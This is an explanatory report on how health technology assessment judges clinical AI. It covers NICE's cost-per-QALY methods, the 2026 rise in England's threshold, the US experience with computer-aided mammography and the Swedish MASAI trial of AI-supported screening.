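# Health technology assessment as a test for deploying clinical AI

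## How health technology assessment decides whether a technology is worth its cost

Health technology assessment (HTA) is a formal judgement of whether a medical technology's health effects and costs justify its use compared with the alternatives. "Technology" here includes drugs, vaccines, blood tests, operations, screening programmes and software. Governments, non-profit bodies and companies in many countries have produced these assessments for more than four decades, according to *Evaluating genetic and genomic tests for heritable conditions in Australia*, and health services use them to write clinical guidelines or decide what to pay for.

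Health systems assess technologies because their budgets are limited. A hospital that spends more on software to read its scans has less for nurses, hip replacements or drugs, and the patients who would have had that care lose some health. Usually nobody can name those patients, but assessors try to count their loss and weigh it against the gain to the people who get the new technology.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body that issues guidance for the National Health Service (NHS), assesses whether a technology is worth its cost. NICE (2022) sets out its main methods in a manual for technology appraisals, a programme that deals mostly with medicines. AI products usually go to a separate HealthTech programme for devices, diagnostics and digital tools, which has its own manual (NICE, 2025). NHS bodies must normally fund a technology within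 three months of a positive appraisal, but they have no such duty under HealthTech guidance.

A HealthTech assessment starts with about ten weeks spent deciding which patients, products and outcomes to consider, and what care to compare the products with. Analysts then take 12 to 30 weeks to gather the studies and build an economic model. A committee hears from clinicians and patients, weighs the model, and can accept the product, accept it for some patients only, or reject it. It can also make a conditional recommendation, which permits use for a fixed period while the NHS and the company collect specified evidence, or a research-only recommendation, which limits the product to studies. These last two options make sense when the value of information, meaning the expected health gain from settling an uncertainty before deciding, justifies the delay.

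### Permission to sell is a different question

NICE assesses a product only if it has, or is about to get, regulatory approval for use in the UK. This approval, called market authorisation, covers only whether the device is safe and performs as its maker claims. In the European Union, the CE mark shows that a device has it. Ntais and Talias (2026) point out in *Beyond CE Marking* that the mark does not show whether patients do better with the device than with existing care, or whether the benefit justifies the full cost. For example, software that finds fractures on X-rays as reliably as its maker claims should get a CE mark. But if a hospital's radiologists already find nearly all of those fractures, buying the software would increase costs with almost no health benefit.

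Devices can also reach patients without any assessment. Ntais and Talias note that hospitals can acquire them through routes such as departmental purchases, leases, donations and service contracts, and that a hospital technology may be in routine use before a national agency has looked at it. In those cases, the first good comparison often comes from a post-market study, which researchers carry out after the product is authorised or in use.

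### Comparator, QALY and ICER

Every assessment starts from a comparator, the care that patients would get without the new technology. For NICE this is normally established NHS practice, and it can be "no activity" where the NHS currently does nothing. The choice of comparator can determine the result of the assessment. Two people read each screening mammogram in Britain, while American clinics mostly use one, so the same AI reader could reduce staff costs in Britain but increase total costs in the United States.

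A committee comparing a cancer drug with a hearing aid needs a single unit of health benefit. NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or an equivalent longer period in worse health. Analysts give each state of health a weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for death, and multiply it by the time a patient spends in that state. A patient who lives four years at 0.75 with treatment has 3 QALYs. If the same patient would have lived two years at 0.5 without it, which is 1 QALY, the treatment adds 2 QALYs. To produce the weights, patients describe their health on a standard questionnaire, preferably EQ-5D, and a representative sample of the UK public makes choices between health states that show how much people value each one.

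NICE also discounts future costs and health effects by 3.5% a year, so a QALY gained in ten years counts as about 0.71 of a QALY today. This lowers the estimated value of screening software, because the hospital pays for it now and any deaths it prevents would have occurred years later.

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER, is the extra cost of the technology divided by the extra QALYs, both measured against the comparator. NICE asks for the full additional cost of introducing the technology, including training, maintenance, infrastructure changes, and any resulting follow-up tests and treatment. It leaves out patients' lost earnings and other productivity costs. Where a product saves staff effort, analysts first count the effort in physical units, such as GP visits or days in hospital, and then price it.

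A committee needs a threshold to judge whether an ICER is acceptable. The policy threshold is the cost per QALY that an agency says it will accept. The opportunity-cost threshold is the spending that produces one QALY elsewhere in the health system. At that cost per QALY, new spending displaces as much health as it adds. An agency can choose any policy threshold, but the opportunity-cost threshold depends on the health system itself and is hard to measure.

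### A worked example

Net health benefit (NHB) is the QALYs a technology gains minus the QALYs that its extra cost displaces:

NHB = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

Suppose an AI reader adds £12 to the cost of each scan and an average of 0.0006 QALYs per patient, compared with radiologists working alone. That average is a little over five hours of full health, but most patients gain nothing and a few gain years. The ICER is £12 ÷ 0.0006, or £20,000 per QALY. Over 100,000 scans, the software costs an extra £1.2 million and gains 60 QALYs.

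We can now apply two thresholds, £25,000 and £13,000 per QALY. The first is the bottom of the range that NICE has used in technology appraisals since April 2026, and the second is a rounded estimate of what the NHS spends to produce one more QALY.

- At £25,000: 60 − (£1,200,000 ÷ £25,000) = 60 − 48 = a net gain of 12 QALYs.
- At £13,000: 60 − (£1,200,000 ÷ £13,000) = 60 − 92 = a net loss of 32 QALYs.

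The two lines describe the same software but make different assumptions about how much health £1.2 million would have bought elsewhere. If £13,000 is right, a hospital that buys the software helps its own scan patients but harms other patients more than it helps these, and the radiology department won't see that harm.

The same calculation gives the most the software could cost before the verdict changes, which is £15 a scan at the higher threshold and £7.80 at the lower. NICE calls this kind of tipping point a switching value, and suggests calculating it for products likely to go through many versions, so that a committee can see how much worse a later version could be before the decision should change.

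Net health benefit also works for technologies that save money but reduce health, where the ICER is easy to misread. Suppose the software replaces a human reader, saves £12 a scan and loses 0.0006 QALYs. The ratio is again £20,000, but it is now the amount saved per QALY lost, so a higher figure is better. Over 100,000 scans, the software would save £1.2 million and lose 60 QALYs. Spent elsewhere, that money would buy 92 QALYs at £13,000 each, for a net gain of 32, or 48 QALYs at £25,000 each, for a net loss of 12. A low opportunity-cost threshold therefore counts against AI that adds cost and in favour of AI that cuts it, provided the saving is cash-releasing, meaning the money can be spent on something else.

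### From a better reading to better health

Most of the difficulty lies in estimating the 0.0006 QALYs in the example, because software that reads scans improves health only if a better reading changes a doctor's decision, the decision changes the patient's treatment, and the treatment works. The invented figure might arise if, in 100,000 scans, the AI picks up 200 abnormalities that the radiologists would have missed. Doctors order a further test for 150 of those patients, and for 60 of them the test leads to earlier treatment, which adds an average of one QALY each. If the clinic that does the further tests is full, however, perhaps only 30 patients get their treatment early. The software is just as accurate, but at the same total cost the ICER doubles to £40,000, and even at the £25,000 threshold the programme loses 18 QALYs net.

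Few trials follow patients from test to outcome, so assessors tend to combine separate studies of the test's accuracy, what doctors do with the result, and the effect of treatment. NICE calls this linked-evidence modelling. The method is weak where it assumes that one study's results apply to the patients in another. For example, a treatment trial may have enrolled people whose disease was already causing symptoms, while the software finds smaller and perhaps slower-progressing disease, so the benefit may not carry over.

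Some studies report only a surrogate outcome, a measure such as polyps found that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as cancer deaths. NICE ranks the evidence supporting a surrogate. Randomised trials showing that a technology's effect on the surrogate matched its effect on the final outcome rank highest, followed by a consistent statistical association and then biological plausibility. The HealthTech programme will accept plausibility alone in a model, but with less confidence in the result.

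Radiology software has much less published evidence for the later steps of this chain than for the earlier ones. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) sorted the studies on 173 CE-marked products using a six-level scale that Fryback and Thornbury devised in 1991. The levels are technical feasibility, accuracy, the radiologist's diagnosis, the choice of treatment, the patient's outcome and costs for society. As of March 2023, 34% of the products had no peer-reviewed study, and another 35% had nothing above accuracy. The remaining 31% had evidence at a higher level, but not necessarily evidence of benefit to patients, since a study showing that radiologists read better with the software than without it counts as level three.

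A large British trial found that AI can speed up X-ray reports without clearly speeding up diagnosis or treatment. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran AI on 93,326 chest X-rays that primary care had requested at five NHS trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software also moved suspicious images to the front of the reporting queue. This cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34, but the median wait for a CT scan, the next test, was 53 days with or without the reordering. Time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days against 46, a difference well within chance, and neither the time to treatment nor the stage of the cancers improved.

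Saving 13 hours at the start of a wait of several weeks was unlikely to do much by itself. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the trusts lacked the capacity to report X-rays at once and arrange the next tests. An earlier study by members of the same team supports this explanation. In that study, radiographers reported the X-ray immediately and sent patients for a same-day CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The newer trial gives a decisive answer only about queue order. The AI ran on every day of the study, so the comparison cannot show whether software that helps radiologists interpret X-rays would find more cancers. The trial does give a sense of the false alarms that would count against such software. Among X-rays on which the software and the radiologist's report disagreed, expert reviewers upheld the software's "opacity" flag 7,931 times and rejected it 11,284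 times.

### Where AI strains the method

Economists developed these methods mainly for drugs and physical devices. *Assessing the Economic Value of Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, by Hendrix, Veenstra and colleagues, argues that AI makes both health outcomes and costs harder to measure. Four features cause much of this difficulty.

After a software update, the existing evidence may describe a version that hospitals no longer use. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of one commercial product on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammography examinations. The older version gave its top risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%.

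Performance varies by site and over time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's mammography software flagged 6.5% of women for recall on stored images from five NHS services. In its first weeks of live use at two services, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3%, and the team had to reset its threshold.

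The benefit is often saved staff time, which is a cash-releasing saving only if the hospital then pays for fewer hours. The time saving may also never appear. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Challenges of Evaluating AI Interventions in Healthcare*, the economist Angel Varghese describes a prostate cancer grading tool whose selling point was saving time, but specialists used it as a second opinion instead.

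Costs outside the licence fee are large and hard to foresee. NHS England put £21 million into chest-imaging AI for 66 hospital trusts. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) found that contracts, IT integration, governance and training took much longer than planned. As a result, only 43 of the trusts had the tools working by June 2025, eighteen months after the intended start.

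## The English cost-effectiveness threshold and its rise in April 2026

The £12 AI reader in the worked example is worth buying at a threshold of £25,000 per QALY but not at £13,000. Economists, most of them at the University of York, estimated the lower figure, the opportunity-cost threshold, from NHS accounts and death records. British ministers chose the higher figure, a policy threshold, as part of a trade agreement with the United States.

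### What the NHS pays for one more QALY

Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015) set out to measure the threshold in *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, when no estimate based on data existed. They used the variation in spending between places. About 150 local bodies called primary care trusts then held most of the NHS budget in England, and each recorded its spending under 23 disease programmes, such as cancer. Martin, Rice and Smith had already used these accounts to study what spending achieves, in *The link between health care spending and health outcomes*. If trusts that spend more on a disease have fewer deaths from it, the size of the difference indicates what extra money buys.

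The team estimated how a trust divides a change in its total budget among the programmes, and then how much a 1% rise in spending on a programme reduces deaths from the diseases it covers. The NHS gives more money to areas with sicker people, so high spending can go with high death rates, and a plain comparison between trusts would mislead. The team therefore used instrumental variables, which are features of an area that affect its trust's spending but are assumed to affect deaths only through that spending.

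In an invented example, a trust with a £500 million budget gets 1% more, or £5 million. It raises spending on circulatory disease by 0.8%, and each 1% rise in that spending cuts the years of life lost to circulatory disease by 1.5%. If the area loses 5,000 years of life to circulatory disease annually, the extra spending saves 0.8 × 1.5% × 5,000 = 60 life-years. If the other programmes save another 60, the £5 million saves 120 life-years, at about £42,000 each.

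Life-years leave out most of what a health service does, such as hip replacements, which rarely prevent deaths. The team therefore weighted the life-years for quality of life and added the effect of spending on illness. They had no direct measure of that effect, so they took estimates of the total QALYs the population loses to each disease and assumed that spending reduces this total in the same proportion as it reduces years of life lost. In the invented trust, this step might turn 120 life-years into 385 QALYs, at about £13,000 each.

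Claxton and colleagues' central estimate of the threshold was £12,936 per QALY, based on spending in 2008 and deaths from 2008 to 2010. At that rate, £10 million bought 773 QALYs. They put the probability that the true figure was below £20,000 at 0.89, and below £30,000 at 0.97. They thought £12,936 was, if anything, too high, because changes in spending had larger effects on health in trusts under financial pressure, and a technology that adds costs increases that pressure.

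The York economists have since repeated the exercise. Claxton, Lomas and Martin (2018), in *The impact of NHS expenditure on health outcomes in England*, tried other ways of isolating the effect of spending. Lomas, Martin and Claxton (2018), in *Estimating the marginal productivity of the English National Health Service*, covered 2003/04 to 2012/13, and a later paper used 2014/15. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, report that the results have converged well below £20,000. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but less so than agreement between fully independent estimates would be, because the same few people produced all of these results.

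The Department of Health and Social Care uses a figure of £15,000 when it assesses the impact of its own policies. It rounded this up from the York figure of £12,936 to allow for uncertainty and for inflation to 2016.

### How NICE's range rose

According to Vallejo-Torres and colleagues, NICE set its range of £20,000 to £30,000 by deliberative judgement in its early years, when there was no evidence on opportunity cost to use. Lomas, Ochalek and Faria, in *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*, describe the range as a summary of past decisions. It did not change for over twenty years, although NICE's manual defined the right maximum as the opportunity cost of whatever new technologies displace. The paper suggests that either NICE thinks its range is a better estimate of that opportunity cost than the measured one, or the range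 reflects something besides displaced health, which NICE should name.

The rise came from a medicines deal with the United States, announced by the government on 1 December 2025, rather than from new evidence on displaced care. Under the deal, British medicines would enter the American market free of tariffs for at least three years. In return, the UK would spend more on new medicines, partly by accepting higher costs per QALY and partly by taking smaller rebates from companies. Ministers had no legal power to set NICE's threshold, so they changed the regulations in March 2026, and NICE raised the threshold to £25,000–£35,000 in April. For appraisals in progress during the change, NICE planned to add £5,000 to the maximum the committee had already set, without further discussion.

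NICE (2025) expected the new range to add three to five medicines or new uses a year. It was already recommending about 70 a year, or 91% of those it evaluated.

### Most AI products stay under the old range

The Department of Health and Social Care confirmed the new range only for technology appraisals, although NICE had proposed extending it to all of its guidance. Most AI products go through the HealthTech programme, whose manual NICE last reviewed in December 2025, before the change. A committee assessing software that reads scans therefore still uses the £20,000–£30,000 range.

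It is unclear who would change this. NICE says it is waiting to hear from the government, but the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) limits ministers' new power to technology appraisals and guidance on treatments for very rare diseases. In the consultation on that power, 89% of business respondents wanted it to cover all NICE guidance on health spending, but most other respondents did not.

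A few AI products may still be judged against the higher range. In December 2025 NICE expanded its appraisal manual's coverage of devices, diagnostics and digital technologies, and it expects to appraise a small number of them by that route. Software with an ICER of £33,000 would fall within the range there, and a positive appraisal would bring a funding duty, but the same software would be over the limit in the HealthTech programme.

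### The argument over the rise

The government holds that the threshold determines how much of the health budget goes to innovative treatments, so elected ministers should set it. It also expects a higher threshold to attract investment from drug companies.

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug companies' trade body, argues for a higher threshold because of inflation. In *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, it calculates that the range lost 47% of its real value between 1999 and 2025. The top of the range would have reached £56,794 if it had kept up with prices. The ABPI asked for an index-linked range of £40,000–£50,000 and acknowledged that the NHS would need more money to pay for it.

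The inflation argument only works if £30,000 was the right threshold in 1999, and nobody had measured it then. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues add that an opportunity-cost threshold depends on which services the NHS would cut next and how much good they do, and both can change in ways that a price index won't track. If the measured figure is updated for inflation instead, the department's own calculation still puts it £10,000 below the bottom of the new range.

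The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation that receives ABPI funding, welcomed the rise with reservations. In *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*, OHE supports having a formal way to change the threshold, and would apply it to devices and digital tools as well as medicines. But it asks whether any evidence supported the £25,000–£35,000 range, and how ministers will calculate the next change.

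Vallejo-Torres and colleagues oppose the rise because they expect it to reduce the population's health. They also argue that the NHS may pay more even for medicines it would have bought anyway, because a company that knows the NHS will accept £25,000 per QALY has little reason to charge less. They ask why analysts should work so hard on the numbers they compare with the threshold if the threshold itself comes from trade negotiations.

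Their strongest evidence on past decisions is a study in the *Lancet* by Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2025), which covers drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. LSE's *More health lost than gained from NHS new medicine spending* summarises it. The drugs gave patients about 3.75 million QALYs and cost the NHS an extra £75 billion. At £15,000 per QALY, that money would have produced 5 million QALYs in existing services, a net loss of about 1.25 million. The drugs cost £20,000 per QALY on average, so the finding of a net loss holds as long as the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for less than that. Claxton and colleagues put the chance of this at 89%.

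The ABPI's reply, *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, stresses that companies pay back any spending on branded medicines above an agreed rate of growth. For the drugs to break even at £15,000, their actual cost would have to be about £56 billion, a quarter less than the estimate.

Wider economic gains could still justify the deal, but they would need to be worth roughly £3 billion for every extra £1 billion that the NHS spends on medicines at £30,000 per QALY. The patients who get those medicines would gain about 33,000 QALYs, while other patients would lose about 77,000. The £3 billion is the net loss of 44,000 QALYs valued at the £70,000 per QALY that the Treasury recommends. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues call the claimed economic benefits largely unsubstantiated. The government's impact assessment for the new power contains no figures, on the ground that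 only a later instruction to NICE would have effects.

In November 2026 the ABPI, the pharmaceutical industry's trade body, gave an early estimate that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the new range (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). The estimate does not include any people who might lose out.

Cross, Claxton and Hill estimated in the *BMJ* that the whole deal will divert about £45 billion from other NHS care by 2036 and cause 229,000 extra deaths, unless the government provides more money (BMJ Group, 2026). A critical appraisal, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objects that this estimate leaves out the benefits of the new medicines and rests on a contested opportunity-cost figure. It also argues that the old arrangement could not have continued because the United States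 would not have allowed it. This last point is a fair objection to the comparator. It affects whether the government should have signed the deal, but not how much health £1 billion buys in the NHS.

### Why £1 billion might cost 77,000 QALYs or 120,000

At the 2015 estimate of £13,000 per QALY, £1 billion of extra cost displaces about 77,000 QALYs. But Claxton and Sculpher, who helped produce that estimate, told the government in an open letter in November 2025 that £1 billion a year of extra cost would cause around 4,500 deaths and lose nearly 120,000 QALYs, which is about £8,300 per QALY. Inflation since 2008 should have raised the cost per QALY, so something else must have lowered it.

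The 2015 estimates imply about 51 deaths for every £10 million, or 5,100 per £1 billion, which is more than the letter's 4,500. The letter's total QALY loss is still larger because it works out at nearly 27 QALYs per death, up from about 15. Few people who die of heart or lung disease had 27 healthy years ahead of them, so most of this loss must come from illness among people who survive.

The most likely explanation is therefore the last step of the method, which converts deaths to QALYs. The University of York says the original research had very limited data for that step and that the team has since extended its work. If £8,300 is right, the AI reader in the worked example could cost no more than £5 a scan.

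### Objections to the York method

The conversion is also the weakest part of the estimate. It uses deaths as a surrogate outcome for all illness, but deaths reflect very little of the harm from depression or arthritis. The economists argue that leaving illness out would mean assuming that money spent on it does no good. That is a good reason to include it, but the assumed proportions could still be wrong. The revision from £13,000 to about £8,300 suggests an error of several thousand pounds is quite possible, although this revision moved the estimate further below NICE's range.

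Other critics doubt the instrumental variables. If a feature of an area, such as poverty, affects deaths directly as well as through spending, the method will misestimate the effect of spending on deaths. The 2018 paper by Claxton, Lomas and Martin responds to this concern, and Vallejo-Torres and colleagues count it among the estimates that agree.

Another objection is that nobody has observed the displaced care. The estimate is an average over everything that trusts do when budgets change, and it does not identify a clinic that closed to pay for a drug. Lomas, Ochalek and Faria reply that NICE can neither choose what the NHS cuts nor find out, so the average effect is the relevant one for its decisions. They also expect displacement to mean mostly longer waits, reduced services and discouraged patients, which are hard to trace to any one purchase. Their reply is less convincing for a single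 hospital that buys software from its own imaging budget, because its managers may know exactly what they gave up, and that could be worth more or less than the average.

The appropriate threshold may also depend on a technology's total cost. OHE's *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81* (2013), on an earlier version of the York report, found "much to admire" in it but also examined what the threshold should be when a technology is too expensive to count as a marginal change. Claxton and colleagues agree that total cost matters, and argue that a very expensive technology should face a lower threshold because it forces deeper cuts, which reach more valuable care. EEPRU, a research unit based at the universities of Sheffield and York, is testing the related idea that each extra pound buys less health as spending grows.

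Finally, the data are old. Primary care trusts no longer exist, and the newest estimate that Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite uses spending from 2014/15. Higher wages and prices since then should have raised the cost of a QALY, while tighter budgets should have lowered it.

### Thresholds and estimates in other countries

England is unusual in having both an official cost-effectiveness threshold and an estimate of opportunity cost. In *Cost-effectiveness thresholds in policy and practice*, Murphy, Griffin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 47 sets of assessment guidelines from 46 countries. Only 20 countries state a threshold, and eight of those set it as a multiple of national income per person, which ignores what the local health budget can buy. Eight countries have both a stated threshold and an estimate of opportunity cost, and the two match only in Colombia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

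| Country | Policy threshold per QALY | Estimated cost of one more QALY |
|---|---|---|
| England | £20,000–£30,000 (£25,000–£35,000 in technology appraisals since April 2026) | £12,936 (2008) |
| Netherlands | €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000 | €41,000 (2010); €73,600 (2014) |
| United States | $100,000–$150,000, from a non-profit institute | $104,000 (2019) |
| Saudi Arabia | SAR 50,000–75,000 | SAR 50,000–75,000 (2018) |
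| Australia | None stated | A$28,033 (2011/12) |
| Spain | None stated | €22,000–€25,000 (2012); €34,000 (2022) |

The two Dutch estimates differ by almost as much as England's threshold and estimate do, so any single figure should be treated as approximate. Murphy and colleagues calculate that England loses 20 QALYs for every million international dollars (a unit that adjusts for price levels) it spends on technologies costing £20,000 per QALY. By the same method, the new minimum of £25,000 raises the loss to about 27. Politics has also affected thresholds elsewhere. Canada tried to bring medicine prices closer to opportunity cost, but gave up after lawsuits and pressure from companies and patient groups.

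The American estimate instead measures the health lost when private insurers pay for an expensive technology, premiums rise, and some people drop their cover. By that estimate, an AI tool that costs $50,000 per QALY would still improve health overall in the United States, but at the equivalent cost in England it would displace more than twice the health it added.

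## Computer-aided mammography in the United States and the later Swedish trial of AI screening

Screening programmes offer women without symptoms a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every year or every few years to find cancers while they are easier to treat. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. Within about fifteen years American radiologists were using it on most screening mammograms, at a cost of more than $400 million a year, although nobody had shown that it helped patients. A Swedish trial that randomised more than 100,000 women has since given newer AI software a much stronger test.

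### An extra fee before the evidence

The studies behind the FDA's approval counted how many known cancers the software marked in sets of mammograms that researchers had selected. But in screening, only about five women in every 1,000 have cancer. The software put up to four marks on an average screening mammogram, and a radiologist saw nearly 2,000 false marks for each mark on a cancer. CAD could help only if radiologists dismissed almost all the false marks and still acted on the rare mark on a cancer they had missed.

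In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Congress had by then required Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to cover CAD, and Medicare raised its payment in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare paid roughly $7 per mammogram for CAD, in addition to the mammogram fee, and many private insurers paid more than $20.

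Clinics earned the fee each time a radiologist used the software, whether or not it found anything, so a clinic that had already bought it would have lost income by switching it off. Joshua Fenton, a doctor at the University of California, Davis, who led the first large study of CAD, gave a second reason for its spread. He said in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, that radiologists worry about missing cancers, and he thought the worry legitimate.

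### Two studies of CAD in routine use

The US National Institutes of Health (2007) announced the results of Fenton's study in *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms*. The study covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women between 1998 and 2002. Fenton's team used a federally funded network that links mammography records to cancer registries to identify the 2,351 women who were diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening. Seven of the 43 clinics installed CAD during those years, and the team compared their results before and after installation, and with those of the 36 clinics that never had it.

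After the seven clinics installed CAD, they recalled 13.2% of women for more tests, up from 10.1%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whose mammograms radiologists read as normal, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. The clinics found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 4.15 before.

Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist flagged, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer, so the increase could easily be chance. The seven clinics had started with a lower recall rate than the other 36, and some of their rise in recalls may have been a drift back towards normal. That can't explain all of it, because their recall rate ended well above the 11.2% at the other clinics. Fenton's team estimated that a proper test of sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms,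 half of them read with CAD.

Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009 at 66 clinics in the same network. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. The recall rate was 8.7% with CAD and 9.1% without. The study didn't report biopsies. To check whether inexperience explained the results, the team excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD, and the results stayed the same.

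More worryingly, among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. The radiologists may have paid less attention to areas that the software left unmarked, as an earlier experiment had found for some kinds of lesion. But this was a subgroup analysis, and the clinics may have used CAD more on difficult cases, so Lehman and colleagues advise caution.

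The two studies found different effects on recalls. By the later period radiologists had probably learned to ignore most of CAD's marks, which would explain why it no longer did much harm but still had no visible benefit. Both studies found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) with CAD, although the increase in the first could have been due to chance. DCIS consists of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct, and some cases would never spread.

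### The calculation nobody had to make

An assessor could have used Fenton's figures in 2007. Per 1,000 mammograms, CAD led to 31 more recalls, about three more biopsies and 0.05 more cancers found, or roughly 600 recalls for each extra cancer. His team published a lower figure of 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each extra cancer, which is consistent with treating the rise in sensitivity as real. They also estimated that CAD would add $550 million a year, or 18%, to the national cost of screening if every clinic used it.

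Lehman's figures can be used to calculate CAD's net health benefit. If CAD finds no additional cancers, it gains no QALYs, while its cost of $400 million a year displaces about 3,800 QALYs at the American estimate of $104,000 per QALY. That estimate is for private insurance, so it applies only loosely to Medicare's share of the spending.

The evidence does not quite rule out a benefit, however. Lehman and colleagues found that the odds of detecting a cancer with CAD could plausibly have been anywhere from 16% lower to 15% higher. The upper figure would mean about 0.6 extra cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms. Total spending was about $15 a mammogram, so each extra cancer would have cost $25,000 to find, excluding follow-up tests. That would be worth paying if finding it gained the patient a quarter of a QALY. With $400 million a year being spent on CAD, a randomised trial would have had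 a very high value of information, and it should have been run before Medicare raised the payment in 2002.

In a commentary on Lehman's study, Fenton called for Medicare to stop covering CAD, as The Hospitalist reported in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*. The separate payment for CAD ended soon afterwards, on 1 January 2017. The two billing codes for CAD disappeared and new mammography codes covered it, according to a notice from the insurer EmblemHealth (2016).

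But CAD lost its separate fee for an administrative reason, not because of any finding about its value to patients. According to AAPC, an organisation for medical billing staff, clinics typically did the mammogram and CAD together, so one code could cover both. AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?* notes that Medicare's mammogram fees were higher in 2017 than in 2016, so they probably still included some of the money for CAD.

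### A randomised trial against two human readers

CAD had raised costs in the United States partly because the single reader there still had to read every mammogram. In Europe, where two readers read each mammogram, software that replaced one of them could save money even if it found no more cancers. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) compared one reader using CAD with two readers in 31,057 English women. The single reader with CAD found nearly the same number of cancers but recalled slightly more women.

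The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested newer software, Transpara, on a similar question. Its makers had trained it on large collections of mammograms. The trial randomised 105,934 women at four screening sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of mammograms got each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

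For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were to display only after reading the image themselves. Radiologists were told to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They knew which group each mammogram was in and could see its score. The trial tested this whole way of working, so it can't show how much of the result came from the scores, the marks or the instruction to recall.

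The trial had an early safety check after 80,033 women, a full report on screening in 2025, and a report in January 2026 on its main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screen is due, or within two years. The rates in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) work out to 82 interval cancers with AI-supported screening and 93 with standard double reading.

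| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| of which in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers within two years | 420 | 355 |

In the Swedish trial, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than those working without it, with almost the same number of false positives. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These results, from a randomised comparison, are much better than any CAD achieved in routine use.

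The trial did not show that AI-supported reading lowered the rate of interval cancers, a weaker result than some reports imply. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a 12% reduction in the rate of diagnosis in the years after screening, but the plausible range ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did so. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but the trial report treats these comparisons as descriptive.

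### Sixty-five extra cancers

The last row of the table matters most for judging the benefit. Because the trial randomised the women, about the same number in each group should have had cancer at the start, yet within two years doctors had diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty.

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 must be cancers that would have been found after the two years, at the next screen or through symptoms. Earlier treatment may help those women. Other cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. She then has surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy and years of drugs, with no benefit to her health.

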